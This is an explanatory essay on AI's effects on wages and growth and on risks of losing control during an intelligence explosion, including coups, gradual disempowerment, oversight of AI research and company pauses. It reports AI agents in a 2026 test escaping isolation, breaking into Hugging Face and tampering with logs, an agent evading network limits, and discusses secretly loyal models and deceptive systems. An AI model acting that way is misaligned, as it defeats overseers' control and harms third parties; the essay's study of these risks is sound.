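Restrepo reaches a more hopeful conclusion, although he assumes that machines can eventually do every job. He divides work into bottleneck tasks, which are essential for continued economic growth, and supplementary tasks, which are not. Producing energy and advancing science are probably bottlenecks, while hospitality and live performance may be supplementary. In his model, machines do at least part of every bottleneck task, but people may keep some supplementary work because compute is worth more elsewhere.

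Once AI can replace workers, the value of the compute needed to replace them limits their wages. If replacing an accountant uses compute that could earn $30 an hour elsewhere, no employer will pay her more than $30 an hour. Better algorithms do not necessarily lower this limit. If every job came to need half as much compute, each unit of compute would produce twice as much and be worth twice as much, so the limit would stay the same. Her wage would fall only if the compute needed for accountancy fell by a larger proportion than the compute needed for other work.

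Restrepo also argues that workers as a group cannot end up earning less than before AGI. They could always withdraw to a zone without AGI and produce what they used to. If they were contributing less than that in the AGI economy, moving them would raise total output, which is impossible if the market already uses everyone efficiently.

The apparent conflict between this result and Korinek and Suh's comes mostly from their different starting points. Restrepo's original economy has no compute or other machines. In the table, wages also end no lower than they began without machines, but they fall by nearly four-fifths from their peak. Today's workers are already past that starting point, because their wages depend on factories, vehicles and offices that other people mostly own. A group that withdrew would have to compete with AI companies to rent them.

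Trammell and Korinek show how competition from robots can lower wages. When robots become efficient enough, investors put money into them instead of equipment that makes human workers more productive. Wages then rise only if the productivity of human work improves fast enough to make up for the lost investment. But if robots and people have somewhat different strengths, building more robots raises total human wages, much as immigrants with unusual skills can benefit the existing workforce. The economist William Nordhaus found that wages could rise rapidly in this case.

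How wages change during the transition depends on whether compute or algorithms are the bottleneck. If the algorithms exist but compute is scarce, Restrepo expects a gradual change in which total wages keep rising. If compute is plentiful and companies are waiting for better algorithms, each breakthrough can suddenly cut the pay of everyone in an occupation. He cites a 2023 estimate that the world's computers could perform 10^21 calculations per second. If a human brain performs 10^16, they could replace only 100,000 people. Capacity has grown rapidly since then, and an AI system may need far less compute than a brain for a particular job, but compute would not necessarily be plentiful as soon as AGI arrived.

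### Wages, income and labour's share

Labour's share of output can fall without wages falling. Suppose people produce 60 units of output and machines produce 40. If the machines' output doubles every three years and the people's stays the same, total output after fifteen years is 1,340. Labour's share has fallen from 60% to about 4%, but every worker still earns the same amount.

Income also includes what people earn from property. Suppose a woman's wage falls from $50,000 to $20,000 a year while the return on investments rises from 5% to 15%. If she has $400,000 invested, her total income rises from $70,000 to $80,000. If she has no savings, her income falls by 60%. The poorer half of American households own only about 2.5% of the country's private wealth, so most of them would be much closer to the case with no savings.

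An economy could therefore become far richer while most of its people became poorer. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating compute as a public resource and sharing its returns. In his model, output would be more than enough to pay for either, but workers whom the economy no longer needs may have little power to demand such a policy.

### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015, published in a journal in 2021), Nordhaus looked for early signs of runaway growth in economic data. In his model, growth accelerates without limit if computers and software can easily replace other goods and inputs. In that case, computing's share of total spending should rise as computing becomes cheaper. Otherwise, its share should fall, as the cost of planning did in the house example.

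Nordhaus also checked whether productivity growth was speeding up, whether the economy was using more capital per unit of output, and whether capital was receiving a larger share of income. Most of the tests were negative. Capital's share of income and information technology's share of all capital were rising, but so slowly that a singularity would be about a century or more away, and he concluded that it was not near.

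His data came from before today's AI models, and investment in computing has since jumped. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, 77% more than the year before, according to Tom's Hardware. His model would predict a rise like this before an acceleration, but it would also happen in a bubble. A lasting rise in productivity growth would be much better evidence, because investment only reflects what companies hope for. Even a century-long trend can't rule out that a new technology will behave differently.

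### How fast companies adopt AI

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that adoption sets the pace of economic change. After someone invents a method, companies must turn it into products, workers must learn to use them, and organisations must adapt. Factories gained little from electricity at first because owners replaced the steam engine with one large motor. The big gains came when they rebuilt factories around many small motors, which took about forty years. Safety rules slow adoption further where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine.

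Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against measuring AI adoption by the number of users. In August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but so infrequently that it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that doctors, lawyers and programmers had taken up chatbots unusually quickly. Using a chatbot requires only a browser, whereas switching to electric motors required new buildings. Dwarkesh Patel went further in late 2025 and called slow adoption an excuse for missing abilities. He argued that an AI system as capable as a person would be easier to hire than a person, because it could read all of a company's files in minutes and the company could copy it once it had performed well.

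Patel is probably right that AI that could take over a whole job would spread faster than electricity did. His argument is weaker for hospitals and courts, where the law may require a person regardless of what AI can do. Cunningham and colleagues expect that politics and regulation could substantially slow the use of AI even if its abilities accelerate. But slow adoption elsewhere would not stop the software loop, which only requires AI companies to use their own models.

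Growth forecasts vary widely, largely because of different assumptions about adoption. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu assumed that AI could affect about 20% of tasks, that companies would find it worth using in 23% of those within ten years, and that it would cut the costs of those tasks by about 15%. Multiplying the three gives a gain of 0.7% over the decade, or 0.07 percentage points a year. Korinek called this a reasonable description of the AI that existed in 2024 in a podcast episode, *Will AI transform economic growth?* The Goldman Sachs economists Briggs and Kodnani had estimated about 1.5 points a year, more than twenty times as much. Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* includes an extreme case in which GDP is 32% higher by 2030.

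### Employment and output in 2026

American companies are adopting AI steadily but not explosively. The Minneapolis Fed's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) reports that the share using it rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, based on the same Census Bureau question. At that pace, half would use it by about 2031. Larger companies are moving faster. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms that reported any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

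Software development is an example of a weak link. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding increase in downloads, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Writing code has become much faster, but deciding what to build, testing it and finding users have not. Downloads are an imperfect measure, however, because a company can gain a lot from software it writes only for itself.

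Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement*, found no general loss of employment in the United States. However, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, up from a gap of 13% in the study's first version a year earlier. Young workers may be more vulnerable because much of what they know comes from books, which AI models have also learned from. Another possible cause is that many of these jobs are in software, where companies overhired during the pandemic and then cut back as interest rates rose. Because the gap has widened since 2025, AI is now a more likely cause than it was then.

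Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that AI chatbots had almost no effect on earnings or hours in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025). They linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records, and could rule out average changes of more than about 2% in either measure. This result is compatible with evidence of a sharp fall in hiring at the start of people's careers, because such a fall can disappear in an average over all ages. The Danish data also come from the first two years of chatbots, before AI agents could complete long tasks alone.

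Employment figures are a poor guide to what would happen near full automation. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages are still close to their peak when machines can do 70% of tasks, then fall by about three-quarters by the time machines can do 90%. The model therefore predicts healthy wages in 2026 both for an economy that will never reach AGI and for one that is well on the way to it.

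## Power and social order after the change

People whose work the economy no longer needs would have to rely on political power for a share of what machines produce. A rapid rise in machine intelligence could weaken that power. It could also bring new dangers faster than parliaments, courts and voters can respond.

### A century of change in ten years

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine that all the discoveries, inventions and upheavals from 1925 to 2025 had happened in the ten years after 1925. The Second World War would have lasted about seven months, and the first atomic bomb test would have come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war, would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the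 negotiations, later wrote that having to decide within 24 hours would have led to a course "filled with far more risks".

AI would speed up research but not the people who have to deal with the results. If people also thought and talked ten times as fast, the only change would be that the same events happened sooner. To capture this mismatch, MacAskill and Moorhouse offer a second version, in which technology advances at its usual pace but everyone is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day.

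Many institutions also keep to slow or fixed schedules. At ten times the usual pace, a great deal of technical change would fit into each of these periods:

| Process | Duration | Equivalent change |
|---|---|---|
| Public notice before the US drug regulator's advisers can meet | 15 days | 5 months |
| US–Soviet agreement on a hotline after the missile crisis | 8 months | Almost 7 years |
| A US presidential term | 4 years | 40 years |
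| The Outer Space Treaty's life so far, almost unchanged | Almost 60 years | Almost 600 years |

These institutions would fail in different ways. A company cannot sell a drug until the regulator approves it, so a slow regulator delays useful drugs but stays in control. Arms control would fall behind, because nobody has to wait for a treaty before building a new weapon. Elections would become a weaker check, because voters would be judging a government on decisions that were technologically decades out of date.

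Institutions have coped with rapid change before. American car makers stopped producing civilian cars in February 1942 and switched to tanks and aircraft parts. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that the last century, despite its chaos and tragedy, left the world richer, freer and more knowledgeable. But wartime governments were pursuing an aim that most of their citizens shared, which is easier than deciding what to aim for. The world was also lucky. During the Cuban missile crisis, a Soviet submarine captain thought war had begun. An officer named Vasily Arkhipov had to talk him out of firing a nuclear torpedo, which he would have had less than an hour to do in the compressed century.

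The strain depends on a tenfold speed-up, which is far from certain. If slow experiments and factory construction limited the speed-up to threefold, a four-year presidential term would contain 12 years of change instead of 40. AI advisers could also help officials keep up, although someone would still have to understand the advice.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that the mere expectation of a technological singularity could set off political movements and serious conflict before the technology arrives, much as a false rumour can ruin a sound bank if enough customers believe it and withdraw their money. He calls such a break in social life a social singularity.

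### Control by a small group

Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, and any of these people can refuse to cooperate. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could remove this check, even in an established democracy. They assume that AI and robots will outperform the best people at the work a ruler needs, including fighting, administration and strategy. They estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company could run between a million and ten billion such systems if each needed as much computing power as a human brain.

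Davidson and colleagues assume that a few people could control AI systems, and describe several ways this might happen. A government in a hurry might deploy robot soldiers without settling whether they should obey the law or the head of state when the two conflict. The head of an AI company might have AI researchers build a secret loyalty into the next generation of models, which would pass it on to their successors until an army used a model that had it. Or a few people might keep the most capable models for themselves and use them to design weapons or hack into military robots. Researchers have already trained models to hide their aims, but Davidson and colleagues think it would currently be very difficult to do this to a major model without anyone noticing.

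Such a regime could last a long time. Human supporters can desert a ruler, but MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a government could save a perfectly loyal model and keep replacing its AI staff with fresh copies.

Davidson and colleagues concede that the danger would be smaller if several companies or governments had equally capable AI, because rivals could keep one another in check. They recommend that armies buy AI from more than one supplier. However, they expect power to become more concentrated, because the best models cost ever more to train and governments may merge projects for security. The first company to automate AI research might also pull far ahead. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that better software alone would bring three years of AI progress in the first four months after full automation. In that case, the gap between the leader's AI and that of a rival four months behind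 would be about as large as the gap between ChatGPT and GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph.

The number of competitors was growing up to 2025. Davidson and colleagues cite data showing that four groups trained models in the most expensive class between 2000 and 2020, and more than twenty had done so since. Other developers could often match a leading model within a year or two, because the compute needed for a given level of ability kept falling. But if three years of progress took four months, nine times the normal pace, a one-year lead would be worth nine years of normal progress. Competition is therefore a good safeguard only if rivals speed up at nearly the same time.

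The balance of power between countries could shift too. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that authoritarian states might outgrow democracies by reinvesting more of their output. In the earlier example of automated industry, reinvesting 80% of output gave growth of 70% a year, while reinvesting 60% would give 50%. If two economies started at the same size and grew at these continuously compounded rates, the faster-growing one would be about 7.4 (e^2) times as large as the other after ten years.

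### Gradual loss of influence

People could also lose control without anyone trying to seize it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions serve people for two reasons: people steer them deliberately, by voting, choosing what to buy or going on strike, and institutions need people to work, pay taxes and fight. That need gives rulers a reason to educate people and keep them reasonably content. If machines do these jobs better, competition will push companies and states to use machines, and rulers will lose that reason. Strikes and boycotts will also lose much of their force.

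A government funded by taxes from AI companies has less to gain from investing in its citizens. Robot police will not refuse to fire on a crowd. Laws that AI systems draft and interpret may become too complex for anyone to challenge without AI. Culture has depended on people to spread it, so beliefs that destroyed their followers tended to die out with them. AI systems that create and spread ideas themselves would remove that limit.

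Fixing one problem can make another worse. If a government taxed AI profits and paid everyone enough to keep them out of poverty, people would depend on a state that no longer relied on them for revenue. Kulveit and colleagues call it relative disempowerment when people stay rich but lose influence. In absolute disempowerment, machines outbid people for land and energy until even necessities become unaffordable.

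Their main historical evidence is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing its people. *Position* (2026), a proposal to tax AI, makes the same comparison and claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments spend heavily on their citizens but give them little say in politics. Citizens of these two countries seem closer to being relatively disempowered. Norway is a counterexample, because it was a stable democracy before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. But Norwegians still work and pay taxes, so Norway is not evidence that democracy can survive when citizens do neither.

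Votes and laws might protect people even if their labour were worthless. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Pensioners have political influence without working, although they also have the support of workers who expect to retire. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) is far more pessimistic and cites the economic historian Karl Polanyi's view that American voters were powerless against owners despite universal suffrage. Polanyi's claim goes too far, since the government American voters had elected introduced Social Security and protected the right to form unions in 1935. But employers still needed workers then, so this does not show that votes would protect people who had no economic power.

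Voting also protects people only while they are the majority of voters. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which robots become legal persons in 2030 and eventually outnumber the human electorate. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that giving every running copy of an AI system a vote would give power to whichever system copied itself fastest. Ten billion copies, the top of Davidson's range for one company, would outnumber humanity. A law could reserve votes for humans, but that would be unjust if some AI systems had interests that deserved representation.

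Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse, and a public that hardly fights back. Workers have fought back before. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to win limits on AI. Jedlička also expects countries to differ, and thinks the European Union's strong protection of workers might help it cope with the disruption.

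Any realistic forecast has to include resistance. However, the Luddites had little lasting success, and a strike works only while the employer needs the strikers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a future in which people do not revolt because automation at first makes their lives better. Countries in this scenario cannot agree to slow down either, because any country that broke the agreement would take the others' markets.

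People can hand over decisions without losing control of them. Shareholders, for example, let managers run a company but can still dismiss them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that disempowerment is permanent only if people lose their influence and also have no realistic way to get it back. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to expect the loss of influence, but it is much harder to show that people in every country would also lose all means of reversing it.

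### Minds that merge and copy

Vinge expected superhuman minds to be the main actors after the singularity. He thought Good's ultraintelligent machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. He considered human extinction possible, but perhaps not the most frightening outcome. Minds of roughly human ability might survive only as components of larger minds, and some of these components might be so single-minded that people today would consider them insane.

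The comparison with rabbits leaves out the fact that developers train AI systems and try to shape their aims. Rabbits had no such influence over humans. But people could lose this advantage, because trainers can correct only the bad behaviour they recognise. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that a system more capable than its trainers might behave well until it had enough power to stop pretending.

Vinge also considered the best outcome he could imagine, in which humans become their own superhuman successors and treat unchanged humans kindly. People might then live as long as the universe. He thought that a mind of fixed capacity would start to repeat itself after a few thousand years, so an immortal mind would have to keep growing. Eventually it might feel that it had nothing in common with the person it had once been.

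A woman of seventy has few thoughts in common with the child she was at five, yet we regard them as the same person because one gradually became the other. The same reasoning might cover a mind that keeps growing, but it works less well for minds that copy and merge. Suppose an emulated woman copies herself, the copy commits fraud, and the two then merge. The merged mind remembers both committing the crime and having nothing to do with it. Punishing her would punish someone innocent, but letting her go would allow anyone to avoid punishment by committing crimes through a copy.

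Vinge suggested that the boundary between self and others might one day depend on how fast minds can communicate. Ordinary conversation carries only about 13 bits per second, and the speakers are clearly two people. Two minds that exchanged millions of bits per second might count as one. But speed alone is not enough, because two data centres backing up files can exchange billions of bits per second without forming a single mind.

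Courts can work out who owes what when companies merge, split or outlive their founders, so the law has some experience with entities like these. *How to Count AIs* proposes a corporate form for AI agents, called the A-corp. This might settle questions of property and liability, but not whether a woman who copies herself and deletes the original has survived. Vinge concluded that the new era would be too different to fit ordinary ideas of good and evil, which assume separate, unchanging minds. He still expected some ethical ideas to apply. Concern about suffering seems likely to, since a mind could suffer even if it had no fixed boundaries.

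### Abundance and better decisions

MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect enormous benefits if people manage the change well. They estimate that technology raised average incomes by about 1% a year over the last century. Another hundred years of such progress would make people about 2.7 times as rich, even without the extra output of robot workers.

They hope the prospect of such wealth would encourage countries to cooperate. If the world economy grew a thousandfold, a fifth of it would be 200 times as large as today's entire economy. A country should therefore prefer a guaranteed fifth to a 20% chance of getting everything. The argument is strong for a country that mainly wants a better life for its people, but weaker for one that fears conquest, because a fifth of the world's resources may not be enough to defend it against a rival with the other four-fifths.

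Richer countries have tended to spend more on safety, fight fewer wars and become more democratic. But in most of them, wealth grew through the work of their own citizens. Judging by the oil states, wealth from another source may not have the same political effect, so machine-made abundance could leave people comfortable without giving them more say in government.

AI might also help people make better collective decisions. In one experiment that MacAskill and Moorhouse cite, short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted a couple of months. AI negotiators could study both sides' secrets, report only the final agreement and delete the rest. AI advisers could earn trust through a record of accurate forecasts.

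An AI adviser with a good record could still be secretly loyal to someone other than its users. It could forecast accurately for years and mislead them only on the one decision that mattered to its real master. Comparing advisers from competing companies would make such deception harder, if enough independent companies still existed. Once AI can argue persuasively for any conclusion, sensible people may also start to distrust clever arguments in general and reject good advice along with bad.

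## Whether people can choose when and how it starts

Slower progress would give governments and safety researchers more time, but Vinge thought nobody could bring it about. He wrote in 1993 that if the singularity can happen, it will, even if every government in the world were "in deadly fear of it". He also wrote that "we are the initiators", and thought that people could influence how the change begins, with small actions making some outcomes more likely than others. He admitted that they might not know which actions were right.

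These claims are compatible, because an event can be unavoidable even when its timing and form are not fixed. Ski patrols rely on this when they set off avalanches with explosives before the slopes open. In 2026, AI companies began to hold back some of their own work, which made it a practical question how much people can choose when and how a singularity starts.

### The argument from competition

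Vinge's case for inevitability has four steps:

1. Every advance in automation gives its owner an economic, military or even artistic advantage.
2. Rivals cannot trust one another to give up that advantage.
3. Anyone who bans or abandons the technology therefore only lets someone else get it first.
4. If a singularity is possible, somebody will keep going until it happens.

He did not spell it out, but the argument depends on rivals being unable to trust one another, since otherwise they might all agree to stop. It also depends on at least one rival being able to continue. If only one company could build the next model, its decision to stop would delay everyone.

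Suppose two countries each score racing ahead alone at 4, both stopping at 3, both racing at 1, and stopping while the other races at 0. Racing is then the better choice whatever the other country does, so both race and score 1, when both could have had 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

However, a government in deadly fear of losing control of its own superintelligence might lower the value of racing ahead alone from 4 to 2. Each country would then prefer to stop as long as the other did too. With these numbers, stopping is the better choice whenever the other country is more than 50% likely to stop. Vinge's argument is therefore strong if governments expect to benefit from winning, but much weaker if they expect to be among the victims and can check on one another.

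### When people have held back

Scientists and governments have given up powerful technologies before, at least for a time. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, because they feared that altered bacteria might spread disease. The pause held until February 1975, when about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under safety rules.

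As in AI today, the people who warned of the danger were leaders in the field, and they were giving up a chance to be first. But most of them worked at universities on public grants, so a government agency could enforce the rules by withholding money. The pause also lasted only about seven months, and no biotechnology industry yet had hundreds of billions of dollars at stake.

Restraint has lasted much longer with human cloning. Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997, and many countries soon banned the cloning of babies. Nearly thirty years later, nobody has produced good evidence of a cloned child. Many countries have the necessary skills, as they do for AI, so this is evidence that a worldwide norm can hold without a world government. However, it is weak evidence about a technology that governments and companies badly want. A cloned baby gives a country no advantage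 over its rivals, and the method was very unreliable, with only one lamb, Dolly, born from 277 reconstructed embryos.

Nuclear testing is a closer match because military rivals gave up something useful. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958 without a treaty, but the Soviet Union started again in September 1961 and set off the largest bomb in history the following month. A 1963 treaty banned tests in the air, in space and under water. The three countries then moved their tests underground, and most of the roughly 2,000 nuclear tests to date came after the treaty. The nuclear powers did not fully stop testing until the 1990s. Between 1999 and 2025, only North Korea is known to have tested a nuclear weapon.

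The great powers had two advantages that AI developers lack. They already had weapons that worked, so they could stop testing without giving up their arsenals. They could also detect a large explosion from thousands of kilometres away. The history of biological weapons shows why detection matters. The Soviet Union renounced them in a 1972 treaty that had no inspections, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in the world.

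AI lies somewhere between these cases. A data centre that draws as much power as a city is hard to hide, so it might be possible to verify an agreement to limit the largest training runs. Research into better algorithms is much easier to conceal, and it gradually weakens any limit on computing power. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today will take about 400 in five years. An agreement could therefore delay the start, but countries would have to keep lowering the limit.

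### Starting, directing and stopping

Control over an intelligence explosion involves being able to start, direct and stop it. A study from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, gives an idea of which ability people could lose first. The study, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), divides AI research into doing the work, reviewing it and making the decisions.

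Companies have already handed most of the work to AI. By November 2026, Claude was writing more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merged. Companies are starting to hand over review too. Each week, software at Anthropic flags about 100,000 transcripts of AI agents' activity, or one or two in every thousand. People read about 50 of those, which is at most about one in a million of all transcripts. People still set the general direction of research and approve large training runs and releases.

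Competition discourages keeping people involved, because waiting for them slows the work. Pistillo and colleagues cite a report from Anthropic that Claude spends about 80% of the time in its working sessions waiting for a person. Removing the waits would make those sessions five times as fast. As AI speeds up everything else, human decisions cause a larger share of the remaining delay, and the temptation to automate them grows.

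People will probably be able to choose whether to start a large training run for as long as such runs cost enormous sums. But an intelligence explosion might not begin with any one decision. Vinge thought the event that set it off would probably surprise even the researchers, who might say they were "just tweaking some parameters". The doubling in pace that METR estimated at Anthropic seems to have happened similarly, as researchers used AI for more and more of their tasks.

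People could gradually lose control over the direction of research. In one recent Anthropic project, AI agents designed every experiment, and the only significant job left to people was choosing the direction. If AI systems took over that job too, a system with aims of its own could favour designs that are hard to monitor, or waste the effort spent on safety.

The ability to stop seems the most secure because people control the electricity supply, but they have to notice a problem before they can respond to it. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of about 1,200 AI agents, which it had tried to isolate from one another. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, reached the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

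Faster systems would leave even less time to react. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by people who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner would surely find a way out over several years, which would feel like only a few minutes to the jailers. Vinge also rejected building strict rules into the machine, because rules strict enough to work would make it less capable than its competitors.

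People could therefore lose the practical ability to stop while they still had the authority to do so. A low rate of human review does not prove that this has happened, since banks also rely on software to flag suspicious payments. But unlike a bank's fraud software, an AI monitor built from the same model as the agents it watches might share their faults.

### A warning from 22 researchers

On 28 September 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) called on governments to prepare. Its 22 authors included two pioneers of modern neural networks, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's Jack Clark. According to *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026), they wrote in a personal capacity.

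Their case relies on Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's estimates that the return to research is between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI. If AI did all the research, the return stayed in that range and nothing else slowed the work, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge many possible obstacles. They call the evidence on compute mixed, and they found no direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow the process. Tom Davidson, Daniel Eth and Anton Korinek co-wrote the paper and also wrote some of the studies it cites, so it does not independently confirm that earlier work. It matters more for who signed it. Senior scientists at two companies that are trying to automate AI research agreed that their success could cause humanity to lose control over AI.

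The paper recommends that governments require companies to report how far they have automated their research. It also recommends that governments develop ways to slow or limit the process and plan for its effects, but it does not call for a halt. The limits could include a cap on how much AI capabilities may increase in a given period and procedures for pausing particular work in data centres. Governments would have to prepare these measures in advance, because an intelligence explosion could be over before they agreed on new ones.

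Time matters most where defence depends on slow physical work. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to make a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each person. In computer security, AI could speed up attack and defence more equally.

The power to slow research is also dangerous. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could use badly designed rules to hold back every company except a favourite. Such rules would increase the concentration of power that many people hope regulation will prevent.

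### The pauses and the threshold

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a slowdown two weeks earlier in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, and that companies had to slow the growth of its capabilities so that work on the risks could keep up. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside every leading company, having industry and democratic governments jointly regulate the pace, and cooperating with China on safety while the United States kept its limits on chip exports. OpenAI's Sam Altman supported giving evaluators the same access as employees, according to ETV Bharat.

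OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks in August after the Hugging Face attack, Axios reported. In September it paused training of its most capable models. Press Trust of India attributed the second pause to an agent that had got around network restrictions during training and questioned an outside chatbot. These pauses show that a leading company can stop training over a serious concern, even while competing with others. But both came after a failure, and a company can respond to a failure only if it discovers it in time.

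Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold that could provide an earlier warning. Cotra explains that the company crosses it when two conditions hold. AI capabilities must be advancing, or Anthropic must expect them to advance, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. AI must also plausibly be the cause, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

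In early November Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. After reading METR's report, Cotra thought Anthropic had already met it. On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. In documentation dated the day before, it had put its new model, Mythos 5.2, below the threshold but called that judgement uncertain. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, because the documentation is about a single model and the announcement is about where the research is going.

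Counting expected progress makes sense because a company that waited for proof would learn of an acceleration only after it had happened. The weakness is that Anthropic set the threshold and also decides when it has been crossed. A warning also gives people a choice only if they act differently because of it.

Twenty days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security and was moving more than 100 others. It had also found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

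Six weeks is a significant delay when the leading American AI companies are often only a few months apart. It would use up nearly half of a three-month lead. But it slows progress by less than six weeks, because Anthropic's small-scale research continues, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). The model that starts training in January may therefore benefit from better algorithms than one started in November.

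Zvi Mowshowitz doubts the whole strategy. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he argues that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence to set a good example, and that this encourages others to race. A company in second place could set the same example. His criticism also applies to Vinge's argument, which treats competition almost as a natural force, because each company that speeds up in case its rivals do gives those rivals a reason to speed up.

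### A speed limit for the feedback loop

Amodei does not think companies can solve this problem voluntarily, because a single company that did not cooperate could endanger everyone. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises the law he wants for the most advanced developers. They would have to assess a model's risks before training it, using it internally or releasing it, and regulators could block any of these steps. Regulators could also stop a model that passed certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety, though Amodei gave no figures for those levels.

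His most specific proposal is a waiting period. For the first 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a much more capable model to help develop the next generation, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version on itself.

A minimum wait between models would put a lower limit on the generation time, so by Ord's theorem growth could not be singular. The speed of growth would still depend heavily on the length of the wait. If training took no time and each model doubled algorithmic efficiency, a 14-day wait would allow 26 generations a year and a 67-million-fold gain in efficiency. A 60-day wait would allow six generations and a 64-fold gain, and a 90-day wait would allow four generations and a 16-fold gain.

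At present the effect would be much smaller. A 14-day wait makes a three-month training cycle about 15% longer, while a 90-day wait roughly doubles it. These figures overstate the slowdown, because the previous model can keep working on the next one during the wait. The rule would therefore slow ordinary progress only a little but have more effect as the loop sped up, as a safeguard against an intelligence explosion should.

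It would also be easy to get around. A company might release ten small improvements that would count as a much more capable model only if regulators added them together. Safety research is another loophole, because a better way to read a model's internal workings, for example, could help engineers make the model more capable as well as safer.

### The case against slowing down

Donald Trump's administration titled its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*, and ETV Bharat notes that the administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves. If the country that leads in AI will dominate the others, any delay in the United States helps China. This reasoning is the third step of Vinge's argument.

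Amodei accepts part of it but rejects a complete halt, because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. He wants the United States to keep limiting exports of AI chips so that it can slow down without losing its lead. Mathur puts American models six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If American companies alone lost two 90-day periods each year, a six-month lead would be gone after one year. The United States could therefore slow down and stay ahead only if the slowdown is short, if China slows down too, or if export controls widen the gap.

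In May 2025 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, called American limits on chip sales to China a failure, saying they had pushed Chinese companies to develop their own chips faster. Nvidia loses sales because of the limits, so he is not neutral, but his claim fits the view that a ban mostly helps whoever does not obey it. The controls may still have slowed China down, because a country can work harder on its own chips and end up with fewer than it could have bought.

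Noah Smith raises a different objection on his blog, Noahpinion: if an intelligence explosion begins at some level of capability, slower progress will still reach that level. If the explosion would otherwise come in 2032, halving the pace of progress would only postpone it to 2037. If it would come in 2028, the same slowdown would delay it by two years. Only a complete halt would prevent it, and Smith doubts that people could ever arrange one, though he is a little more optimistic than Vinge about a slowdown. He also expects safety work to fall behind as soon as the explosion starts, because the superintelligent system would from then on decide for itself what it should want.

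His arithmetic is right, but it leaves out the work people could do in the extra years. A system that redesigns itself will presumably judge each change by the aims it already has, so its aims at the start matter a great deal. If safety researchers kept up their present pace, five extra years would let them do twice the work they could do before 2032 under Smith's first scenario. The gain would be smaller if they needed more capable models to study, since those would arrive later too.

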